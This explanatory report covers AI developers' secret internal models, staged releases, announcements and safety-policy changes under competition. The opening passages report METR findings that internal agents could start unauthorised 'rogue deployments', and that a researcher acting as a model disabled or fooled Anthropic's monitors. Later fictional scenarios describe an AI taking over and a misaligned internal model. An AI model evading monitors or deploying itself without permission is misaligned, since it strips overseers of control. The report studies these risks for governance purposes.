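METR also concluded that companies' internal AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. But they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

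David Rein, a METR researcher, tested part of Anthropic's internal monitoring by acting in place of an AI model. According to Charnock and colleagues, he spent three weeks on this. He disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, although they would have caught him almost immediately if they had also read his notes and brainstorming. A company that keeps a system secret has to rely on this kind of monitoring to know what the system is doing, and fewer outsiders can find faults in the monitoring.

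The Frontier Risk Report was meant to assess danger, not to measure how far ahead internal models were. METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives a better idea of the gap. It draws on benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal data and interviews, and estimates that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The technical document for Anthropic's Haiku 5.5 model had put the figure at 1.7. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.

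The difference is small compared with METR's 95 percent confidence interval, which runs from 1.5 to 2.8. But unreleased models can change how the trend looks as well as its size. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi argues that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably believe that Claude Mythos was a single jump and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. He thinks the internal models rule that out.

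METR refers to three of these models as Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them in July, August–September and September–October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic gave METR different codenames from the ones it uses internally, which makes it harder for outsiders to match a model in the study to a later product. At 1.9 times the earlier pace, a developer that kept its models internal for three months would hide what used to be almost six months of progress.

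Staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, twice the gain they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR gave these answers little weight because they came from informal polls that took staff little effort, and because a person working faster does not necessarily make the company faster.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He wrote that the redacted evidence was commercially sensitive and useful to other developers, and accepted that removing it made METR's work harder to check.

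OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced on 8 September that an internal system had solved a problem open for about 90 years. It reported a proof that a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI described the model it used as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*.

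GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest public model, began reaching customers on 3 September. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that the agents found their proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started. The first agent must therefore have started by 2 September, so OpenAI was already using a stronger model internally when it released Astra.

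The proof is weaker evidence of how large the gap was, because part of the achievement came from computing power that few customers could afford. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents in parallel, which cost millions of dollars. Zvi quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who similarly says that AI companies can do much more than the public even with the same model. OpenAI also published a version of the proof in Lean, a language that lets computers check mathematics, so anyone can check the result without access to the model. A developer can therefore demonstrate an ability while hiding the system behind it.

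### What could give a project away

The same proof shows how quickly news can travel between rivals. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, made a breakthrough on 15 August after almost a year on related problems. By 1 September, OpenAI had heard a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven questions that each carried a $1 million prize. It ran its internal model on all the problems still open, and later traced the rumour to Buckmaster and Alpöge.

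The rumour seems to have been exaggerated. The night before OpenAI's announcement, the pair posted a result on the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction and are not the subject of a prize. An inaccurate report about a rival was enough to start an expensive effort, as it was with the supposed missile gap of the 1950s.

Buckmaster and Alpöge had also kept their drafts in Codex, an OpenAI tool. Buckmaster asked whether OpenAI's model had used their sessions, and says he got no answer about training. OpenAI says it did not access the pair's user data while working on the proof. A team that develops a secret idea with a competitor's tools has to trust the competitor with it.

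A secret is more likely to leak the more people know it and the longer they have to keep it. If each insider has a 0.5 percent chance of leaking it in any month, independently of the others, the chance that 200 insiders all keep it for six months is 0.995^1200, or about 0.2 percent. For 20 insiders the chance is about 55 percent over six months and 9 percent over two years. These numbers are invented, and colleagues may influence one another, but the calculation shows why a small team with a short project is much more likely to keep its secret. Staff who move to another company can also take a method with them without disclosing that the model exists.

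Computing and electricity use are hard to interpret. A large data centre is difficult to conceal, and an outsider who knows its power supply can estimate how many chips it could run, but cannot tell what the chips are doing. If a developer moved a third of its chips from customers to internal research, its electricity use might barely change, although customers might notice slower responses or tighter usage limits. Chip makers and cloud providers see the size and timing of orders and could guess that a big training run was coming, but they would not learn how well it went. A project that depended mainly on a better method would leave fewer of these traces.

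Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies report how much of their internal computing goes to internally deployed models, because a rising share could show that AI is taking over more of the research. They warn that publishing these figures might prompt rivals to speed up their own internal research, so they recommend rounded or summarised figures, or confidential reports where even a summary might worsen the race.

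A government whose spies had stolen a model would have little reason to announce the theft, so the project could stay secret from everyone else. A hostile state could then know more about a system than the developer's own regulator. In three interviews, participants doubted that companies could keep an advantage to themselves, citing spies, staff who change jobs and rivals who make the same discovery independently.

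Finally, outsiders can discover a secret system through what it produces. A company that suddenly solved famous problems or launched dozens of excellent products would invite questions. It could avoid suspicion by delaying the results or crediting them to human staff, but it would then lose some of the income and prestige that made the system valuable.

### Two imagined secret projects

The physicist Max Tegmark opened his 2017 book *Life 3.0* with a fictional example of near-total secrecy. The Omega Team, a small group inside a company, builds Prometheus, an AI that is good at designing AI systems and greatly improves itself within days. The team keeps it cut off from the internet. Prometheus first earns money by doing small online tasks that people would normally do, then makes films and television programmes, whose origin the team hides with a cover story. Later the team sells Prometheus's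 inventions through shell companies, buys influence over news and politics, and eventually takes control of the world.

This plan depends on speed. If Prometheus had needed two years of research instead of a few days, the team would have had to keep its members loyal and find money for chips long before it had anything to sell. The team also needs products that earn a great deal without revealing that an AI made them, and Prometheus must stay confined while it does all this work. Today's frontier developers, by contrast, have outside investors, thousands of staff, and rivals who watch them closely.

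*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes a fictional American developer, OpenBrain, that keeps a model called Agent-2 for its own research in early 2027. OpenBrain's leaders, some of its staff and a few dozen officials know what the model can do, but the public does not. China steals it within weeks. OpenBrain uses Agent-2 to build stronger systems and sells a smaller version of one of them in July. In October, a whistleblower gives a newspaper a memo describing signs that the latest internal model, Agent-4, is misaligned.

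OpenBrain needs to hide only how good its best model is, and only until that model has produced a better one. It doesn't hide its existence or its data centres. China learns the secret, but the public does not find out for months, which is long enough for the research to speed up greatly. The plan would work less well if OpenBrain needed customers to pay for its best model straight away, or if regulators could inspect that model from the start.

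Zvi thinks METR's estimate for Anthropic is several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. Even if he is right, that doesn't make the scenario's theft or whistleblower more likely. Both stories help identify what a secret project would need, but they aren't evidence that one exists.

### What the law requires on internal use

Two state laws cover developers' internal use of their own models: California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December and due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Kwon and Casper, who analysed the rules as of January 2026, found the two laws' provisions nearly identical. Large frontier developers must explain how they assess catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also review these assessments before deciding to use a model "extensively" internally.

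The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, covers systems that a company puts into service for its own use, with a narrow exception for those built solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper read this as covering most general-purpose models that a company connects to internal tools, although nobody has tested the boundaries. The EU's code of practice sets out how developers that sign it should manage the most serious risks throughout a model's life.

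| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal use | Confidential summary every quarter | Confidential summary every quarter | General risk framework; detailed model report only once the model is on the market |
| Serious incidents | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours | Must report them throughout the model's life |
| Who decides whether a change to a model matters | The developer | The developer | The developer |

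Both American laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, require a developer to report within 24 hours any incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose work involves assessing or managing critical safety risks. Kwon and Casper find no equivalent protection in the RAISE Act, but unlike SB 53, it requires large developers to register.

The largest gap in the American laws is verification. They require summaries, not the underlying test results, and provide no independent way to check them. New York will know which developers it covers but not which systems they use internally. Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could argue that a model is still in development even as it does more and more of the research.

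Timing is another weakness. In the earlier example, company A keeps its models secret for six months and would probably owe two quarterly summaries. If it assessed the first model in January and then improved it a little every day, it could treat each change as too small to disclose. By the next summary, the system might be far more capable than the one it assessed.

Even if company A followed these American laws, company B and the public might still learn nothing about its lead, because the summaries are confidential and public reports are required only for models released externally. Confidentiality protects trade secrets and avoids alarming rivals, but it leaves a few officials as the only outside check. IAPS's *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* recommends that a developer write a risk report and justify its safety case whenever it starts using a substantially more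 capable or riskier model internally. That would at least tie the report to the model's arrival instead of a fixed schedule. Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

### Power in the hands of a few insiders

A hidden system could give its controllers power that nobody outside had agreed to. In six of the interviews, participants worried that the first organisation able to automate AI research would use that ability to widen its lead over everyone else. One former frontier-company researcher feared that the winner might gain permanent control over AI development. The group directing the system might be much smaller than the organisation's staff.

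Kwon and Casper point out that an employee with the right permissions could redirect an internal system towards harmful goals. A helpful-only model would not refuse, and it might already have access to the company's code and users' private data. A chief executive could do the same with less fear of being stopped, since the executive might also control the monitoring.

At present, such a plan would need many people's help. Engineers can refuse to work on it, resign or tell a journalist. If AI systems took over their work, fewer people would need to know the secret. In the leak example, cutting the number of insiders from 200 to 20 raised the chance of keeping the secret for six months from 0.2 percent to 55 percent. Automation could therefore make a project easier to hide while giving its leaders more power.

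METR's findings suggest that Anthropic had not reached that point by October 2026, because its research still advanced mainly through AI helping people. A company's leaders would also depend on outsiders for chips, electricity and money, unless their system became powerful enough to replace or coerce them.

Charnock and colleagues propose that developers disclose roughly how many employees can use internal models, how senior they are and which uses the company forbids. IAPS proposes reporting signs of insider threats to regulators in confidence. Such reports would be most useful if they did not depend entirely on the executives they were meant to restrain. Telling a government helps only if the officials who are told are themselves accountable. In *AI 2027*, some officials know about Agent-2 from the beginning, but the public has no say in how OpenBrain uses it.

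## Staged release and the controlled announcement

A developer with a powerful new model has to decide who can use it and who to tell about it. An ordinary product launch does both on the same day, so the two decisions are easy to confuse. In April 2026, Anthropic publicly announced Claude Mythos Preview but let only about 50 organisations use it. Microsoft did the opposite in February 2023, when it opened a preview of its new Bing search engine without revealing that it ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. People used the model for five weeks before the companies told them what it was.

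In a staged release, the developer gives access to a model in steps, each time either widening the audience or switching on more of the model's abilities. In a controlled announcement, the developer chooses when to disclose something, to whom and in how much detail.

### What each step buys and gives away

| Who has access | What the developer gains | What rivals can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff | Testing, and help with research | Little, unless someone leaks |
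| Outside testers | Faults that staff missed | Rough level of ability, if testers publish |
| Selected defenders | Time to repair weaknesses before attackers can use the model | That the ability exists and customers want it |
| Paying customers | Revenue, and feedback from unexpected uses | Measured ability, and outputs to train on |
| Anyone who downloads it | Wide scrutiny and goodwill | The model itself |

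Each step in a staged release is harder to reverse than the one before. A developer can cut off a customer who misuses a model on its own servers, but it cannot recall a file that people have downloaded. A leak can also make a model's weights public before the developer intends. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, and its weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

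Rivals limit the head start that a restricted release can give defenders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can find 100 serious flaws in widely used software and that selected defenders repair ten a week. If they have exclusive access for six weeks, 40 flaws remain when attackers get the same ability. If a less careful rival releases an equally good model after two weeks, 80 remain.

An announcement can bring a rival's release forward, depending on what it discloses. Suppose a rival has four possible approaches, only one of which works, and needs three months to try each. Trying them one at a time takes 7.5 months on average. If the announcement reveals which approach works, the rival needs only three months. If it reveals only that one of them works, the search takes as long as before, but the rival's managers are more likely to fund it.

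### GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, on 14 February 2019. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it explained that it was withholding the full model because it feared malicious uses. It instead published a version with 124 million parameters, about 8 percent of the full model's 1,558 million. In May, as MIT Technology Review reported, OpenAI changed its policy to releasing larger and larger versions. It released a version half the size of the full model in August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

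Between stages, OpenAI looked for misuse and let research partners study the larger versions. It warned in August that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the half-size model, could change the plan, but neither did. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's report on the experiment, found minimal evidence of misuse. That is weak reassurance, because machine-written text is hard to spot and the trial lasted only months. Partners at Cornell University also asked people how credible they found GPT-2's writing. OpenAI reported scores of 6.91 out of 10 for the full model and 6.72 for the half-size one, so releasing the full model probably added little danger from more believable text.

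Rival developers released larger language models before OpenAI had finished its staged release, which it completed mainly as a test case for more powerful models to come. Some researchers considered the policy a smart precaution, while others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. It could have been both, because calling a model too dangerous to release also advertises how good it is.

### GPT-4 and the forecasters

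OpenAI launched GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. The company's staff, outside testers and a few business partners had access during the six months of safety work before the launch. Paying ChatGPT subscribers got the model on launch day, while developers joined a waiting list.

OpenAI worried that launching GPT-4 would make other developers hurry and lower their safety standards, a danger it called "acceleration risk". It recruited expert forecasters to predict how changes in the timing, publicity and method of sale would affect measurable signs of acceleration. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* reports the forecasters' view that delaying the launch by a further six months would help, as would publicising it more quietly than GPT-3.

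OpenAI did not wait another six months, and Greg Brockman demonstrated the model in a live broadcast on launch day. The company also doubted that keeping publicity quiet would achieve much when people can easily try a new ability for themselves. It gave no example, but ChatGPT fits, because its users publicized it after OpenAI introduced it in November 2022 as a "research preview".

Nobody can check the forecasts, because only one version of the launch took place. Competitors did speed up afterwards. Google merged its two main AI laboratories in April 2023 and released Gemini, its answer to GPT-4, that December. But ChatGPT had already alarmed Google, and Anthropic launched its first Claude model on the same day as GPT-4, so Anthropic must have prepared it beforehand. The exercise shows that OpenAI launched GPT-4 despite expert advice that waiting would ease the race, but it is weaker evidence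 of what a delay would have done.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview at the start of April 2026 but did not put it on sale, because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. To give defenders a head start, an initiative called Project Glasswing provided access to launch partners including Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic also published a 244-page document about the model. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the company had never before published such a document without selling the model.

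Anthropic later invited about 150 more organisations, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. The public waited about two months for a version with stronger safeguards, which came out in June. Access to the less restricted line remains limited.

Rivals moved towards the same market. After Mythos appeared, a Google executive told customers not to expect a separate cybersecurity version of Gemini, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Favors General-Purpose Gemini Models Over Cybersecurity‑Specific AI*. By 21 July Google had released one, Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, and, like Anthropic, restricted access to give defenders a head start. Quartz (2026) cited a CNBC report that the release positioned Google to narrow the gap with Anthropic. Google was improving its models anyway, so Mythos may have changed only what Google chose to sell. That change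 seems to have come quickly, and Google, as a launch partner, had been able to try Mythos before releasing its own product in response.

The announcement also reduced Anthropic's control over who could use its models. The successor model, Mythos 5, came under US export controls and was unavailable for a time. Notices on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page show that the company restored access for a set of American organisations only after the government approved. Any developer that publicly calls its model dangerous may lose sole control over access to it.

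### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI told the public about Astra's most worrying ability before finishing its measurements. On the night of 6 August 2026, the company concluded that it could not rule out a Critical rating in cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety rules. A model reaches that level if, for example, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. OpenAI published the warning the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), saying it wanted to be transparent with the public and the security community. It promised to let government agencies and selected AI safety organisations test the model.

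OpenAI gave the news of Astra's delay to one outlet first. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted a White House official, who confirmed that OpenAI had voluntarily told the administration about the delay. The government was still drafting its process for reviewing models before release, and companies did not yet know how long a review would take or who would see their models.

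On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and described how it had used the time. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's other safeguards would have to stop the rest, about one attempt in twelve.

The rollout began on 3 September, 27 days after the warning, with a limited set of organisations. Paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days. OpenAI staged access to the advanced cyber functions separately, starting with a small group of testers and then a wider circle of defenders. The general version could review and repair code but refused to write demonstration attacks. In *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), Semafor compared this approach with Anthropic's handling of Mythos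 and thought OpenAI was trying to regain the initiative.

The 27 days did more for OpenAI's own safeguards than for defenders, most of whom could not use Astra until shortly before everyone else. The warning also gave competitors almost four weeks' notice, and they kept releasing models. Google announced its own restricted flagship model before the end of the month.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. It first gave access to members of its Fairwind Program for government agencies, security companies and selected cloud customers. The programme had more than 650 partners, according to Inc. Russia, a business news site. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* (2026) reported that Google gave these defenders and its own teams a version without the usual restrictions on cybersecurity work. Google was also taking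 part in the US government's voluntary process for access before release.

General sale began on 13 October, when *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Free users still had to wait, according to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*.

During the restricted fortnight, Google advertised Argon at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. This was a fifth of Astra's price, although Google planned to double its rates later. Customers may hold off buying from a competitor after such an announcement, even though they can't yet test the alternative. The announcement did not visibly slow rivals. Anthropic and OpenAI both launched improved models in November, though they would have been working on those before Argon appeared.

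| Model | First outside users | Wait for wider access |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Research partners, for the larger versions | 9 months for the full model |
| GPT-4 | Testers and business partners | About 6 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 50 organisations | About 2 months, for a version with stronger safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra | A limited set of organisations | Days, without advanced cyber functions |
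| Gemini 4 Argon | Fairwind members | 13 days |

The waits have become much shorter while the models have become more dangerous. Competition is a plausible cause, but the releases are not directly comparable. OpenAI could not recall GPT-2 once people had downloaded it, whereas the developers of later models run them on their own servers and can add restrictions after launch.

### Why developers exaggerate, or play things down

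An announcement reaches several audiences, and each gives the developer a different reason to slant what it says. Investors and customers reward impressive claims. Two days before Astra's launch, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI regarded sales of defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue. When OpenAI warned about the model's hacking ability, it was therefore also telling potential customers what they could buy. Governments may respond to the same claim with restrictions, as Anthropic found, which gives a developer reason to play down its model's abilities or emphasise its precautions. The public needs to know about dangers, but most people can't check what they hear.

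A leader that exaggerates its lead to rivals is taking a gamble. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, with enmity at 1, a leader that is 0.1 ahead can maintain a safety level of only 0.1 if both teams know the gap. If the leader convinces its rival that the gap is 0.9 and the rival gives up, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.9 and win with a 10 percent risk of disaster. But if the rival drops every precaution to catch up, it beats the leader with a system that is certain to cause a disaster.

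OpenAI's launch of Astra shows how a company can claim more than its evidence supports without fabricating any numbers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* called it "the world's most intelligent and aligned model". Further down, the same page listed Astra at 61.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 65.7. Astra led on many other tests, so whether it was the "most intelligent" depended on which tests were counted. Six days later, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) qualified the alignment results and added that not observing failures did not establish that the model was reliable in every setting.

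### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The most widely repeated number was Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3, which OpenAI announced as 99.9 percent. Its table listed GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8 percent. The test is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, so a player has to explore each game, work out its goal and plan a solution. People can solve all of the games.

Both figures were genuine, but they came from different set-ups. A model playing these games needs some way to remember what it has tried. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, runs a Standard harness (the software that connects a model to the games) that is the same for every company's models and lets them carry forward only the notes they choose to write. Its Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features that the developer designed. These preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and compress long conversations.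 ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for both at each setting of how much the model reasons before acting:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |

Astra did almost as well at low effort as at high when it had the developer's memory features, but effort mattered a great deal without them. Much of the difference between 62.7 and 99.9 percent therefore seems to come from memory rather than reasoning ability.

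GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced how the mismatched comparison of 99.9 with 7.8 spread and admitted that its own launch coverage had repeated it. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that it had changed two settings for Astra. In July, it reasonably argued in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the standard set-up had held GPT-5.6 Sol back. But if the same settings would also have tripled the 7.8 percent, the score to compare with Astra's 99.9 was about 23 percent.

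The Standard harness score is better for comparing companies because every model works under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter score is closer to what a customer gets. ARC Prize now publishes both, with labels. Neither score establishes that Astra is AGI. ARC Prize called the result a major milestone but declined to claim that Astra is AGI. It had warned when it introduced the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

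### Who decides whether a claim of AGI is true?

ARC Prize could settle the dispute about the scores because it ran the test itself. OpenAI and Microsoft had once agreed on how to verify the larger claim of reaching AGI. Their agreement of October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to verify any such declaration by OpenAI. OpenAI would pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, would keep exclusive rights to offer OpenAI's models to developers until AGI arrived. Because a great deal of money was at stake, OpenAI had reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had reason to dispute it.

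The companies revised the agreement in April 2026. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, regardless of what its technology achieves, so they no longer depend on a panel. The revision also ended Azure's exclusivity, and OpenAI offered Astra through Amazon's cloud service as well.

This meant that claiming AGI had fewer consequences. When Brockman said in September that he believed OpenAI had reached it, his remark no longer threatened Microsoft's income, and nobody had a contractual reason to test the claim. OpenAI itself stayed vague. Its forum post *Introducing GPT-6-Astra* linked the phased rollout to making sure that AGI benefits everyone, which readers could take as a claim to have built AGI or as a restatement of the company's mission.

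### The announcement of August 1945

After years of secrecy, US officials prepared statements revealing the atomic bomb well before the first attack. On 6 August 1945, sixteen hours after the bombing of Hiroshima, the White House issued one in President Harry Truman's name. In it, Truman declared that the United States had won "the battle of the laboratories" against Germany. The statement gave the project's cost as $2 billion, identified its main sites and put the bomb's power at more than 20,000 tons of TNT, but it left out the technical processes of production.

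Six days later the government published a technical history by the Princeton physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report explained the physics and the project's methods for separating uranium-235 and making plutonium in reactors. It left out the design of the bomb and many of the engineering details needed to build the factories. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, wrote in the foreword that nobody should ask for more and anyone who disclosed more without permission could face severe penalties. The report informed the public and showed American scientists how much they could safely say.

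On 20 August 1945, Joseph Stalin set up a special committee with wide powers to build a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union published a Russian translation of the Smyth Report in 1946 and tested its first bomb in August 1949, about four years before the date American intelligence had considered most likely.

The sequence makes the announcement look more damaging than it probably was. The bombing of Hiroshima had already revealed the most important fact, that such a bomb worked. Soviet spies had also been reporting on the project for years. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, handed over a description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, and the first Soviet bomb closely followed that design, which the Smyth report left out. The report did show which approaches worked, and in the earlier example that kind of disclosure cut the search from 7.5 months to three. A country without spies would have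 gained more from it. The Soviet Union may have benefited mainly because the report confirmed stolen information and gave engineers a text they could read without access to secret files.

The American government controlled the wording and timing of its announcement but could not control what its rivals inferred from the event itself. An AI company that demonstrates a new ability has the same problem, however little it publishes about its methods.

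### Whom to tell first

Early knowledge can be useful to governments and outside experts. Software makers can repair flaws before criminals learn of them, as OpenAI intended when it reported two flaws that Astra had found during testing. These repairs can protect people who never had access to the model, such as patients at a hospital that uses the repaired software. Experts can also check a claim before a rival hears it and hurries out of fear. A false claim made on launch day spreads faster than its correction, as the 99.9 percent figure did.

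But whoever hears first gains an advantage. Anthropic's first partners for Mythos included some of its direct competitors, and the government later restored access to Mythos 5 only for American organisations. A company that chooses its own testers can also drop those who embarrass it. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes that a neutral board decide who gets early access, so that auditors can share unflattering results without fear of losing it. That would help with choosing testers, but it would not make officials answerable to the public.

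Secrecy between a company and a government can also damage trust between rivals. At the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945, Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies, so the secrecy was hiding it more effectively from the American public than from him. The year before, the physicist Niels Bohr had urged Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill to approach the Soviet Union in the hope of agreeing on controls before the bomb existed. They refused, and nobody knows whether Stalin would have agreed.

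Telling everyone at once lets customers, journalists and independent researchers test a claim, and it can correct rumours like the one that led OpenAI to pursue the Millennium Prize Problems. It also shortens the lag before rivals notice that a company has sped up. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can keep to a slower pace only if that lag is short enough. But attackers hear the news at the same moment as defenders, and rivals may learn what to copy.

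A developer can avoid much of this conflict by treating different kinds of information differently. Methods and working attacks are dangerous in themselves, so there is a good case for sharing them only with people who can repair the damage or check the claim. The developer can still tell the public that a model has reached a dangerous level, who has access to it and what is being done about it, without revealing how to build one. This may still make rivals hurry, but they would probably find out before long anyway. Fixing a date for publishing the rest would give defenders a head start without making the secrecy permanent.

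OpenAI's warning of 7 August came close to this arrangement. The public heard about the danger within a day of the company's decision and learned nothing that would help anyone reproduce Astra. The public also had only OpenAI's word for how dangerous the model was, because the promised outside tests had not yet happened.

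## What competition has done to safety at AI companies

Competition has changed what AI companies promise about safety. OpenAI and Anthropic both take rivals into account in their safety policies, and Anthropic cited competition as its reason for dropping a promise to stop. It is harder to tell whether competition has made their systems more dangerous. Between 2023 and 2026, the models became far more capable, the companies grew, the public paid more attention, and California and the European Union began to regulate. Each of these changes could have affected a company's behaviour even without rivals.

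### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its policy for handling its most dangerous models, covers "severe harm", defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In April 2025 the company added a clause about competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, "we may adjust our requirements".

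To use the clause, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have really changed. It must also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective, presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared. Researchers at GovAI, an AI governance research institute, also raised concerns about policies that let companies lower their safeguards because of a competitor's release, according to its *Annual Report 2025*.

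Small adjustments could add up. Suppose developers take turns loosening their safeguards, and each step raises the overall risk by 5 percent, which the developer considers too little to matter. After ten steps, the risk is 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63 times the original risk. Public acknowledgement would at least let outsiders count the steps. The clause is good evidence that OpenAI wanted the option of weakening its safeguards in response to a careless rival, but not that it has ever done so.

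Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026. It dropped the pledge in its Responsible Scaling Policy to stop training any model that reached certain danger thresholds unless it could be certain the model was safe, as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the pledge. Anthropic argued in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) that if a careful developer paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

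A company's own explanation is better evidence of cause than two events coinciding. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared had not yet arisen, so it was responding to what it expected rivals to do. Competition was not the only reason. According to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, thinks the earlier strategy of making specific commitments was a mistake and prefers aspirational goals. Zvi regards the change as a matter of trust, because Anthropic had promised not to go ahead if doing so would be dangerous. In the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, readers disagreed about whether such promises had ever meant that Anthropic would pause alone. Anthropic's description of the old policy, according to which the commitments applied whatever other developers did, supports the view that they had.

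The new policy weakened a promise about the future, but not the safeguards already in use. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* found that Anthropic was not lowering any existing protection. The remaining promises to delay are conditional on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, sets them out:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
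|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, and delay if necessary |
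| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

None of these covers a careless rival close behind, the case Anthropic gave as its reason for changing the policy. In that case, it promises only to "strongly consider" pausing. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, when both sides can see the gap, the leader lowers its safety level most if its rival is close.

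The first two commitments apply only when a model could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or when the pace of AI progress has doubled for reasons that plausibly include automated research. METR estimates that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, which is close to the doubling in the second condition, although METR may not have used the same baseline. The commitments could therefore apply soon.

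On 14 May 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. Eight days later, it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. In the policy's changelog, Anthropic says that theft by insiders had little effect on the risks the standard was meant to control. The timing suggests that a deadline may have influenced the decision, but it doesn't show whether Anthropic would have decided differently with another six months.

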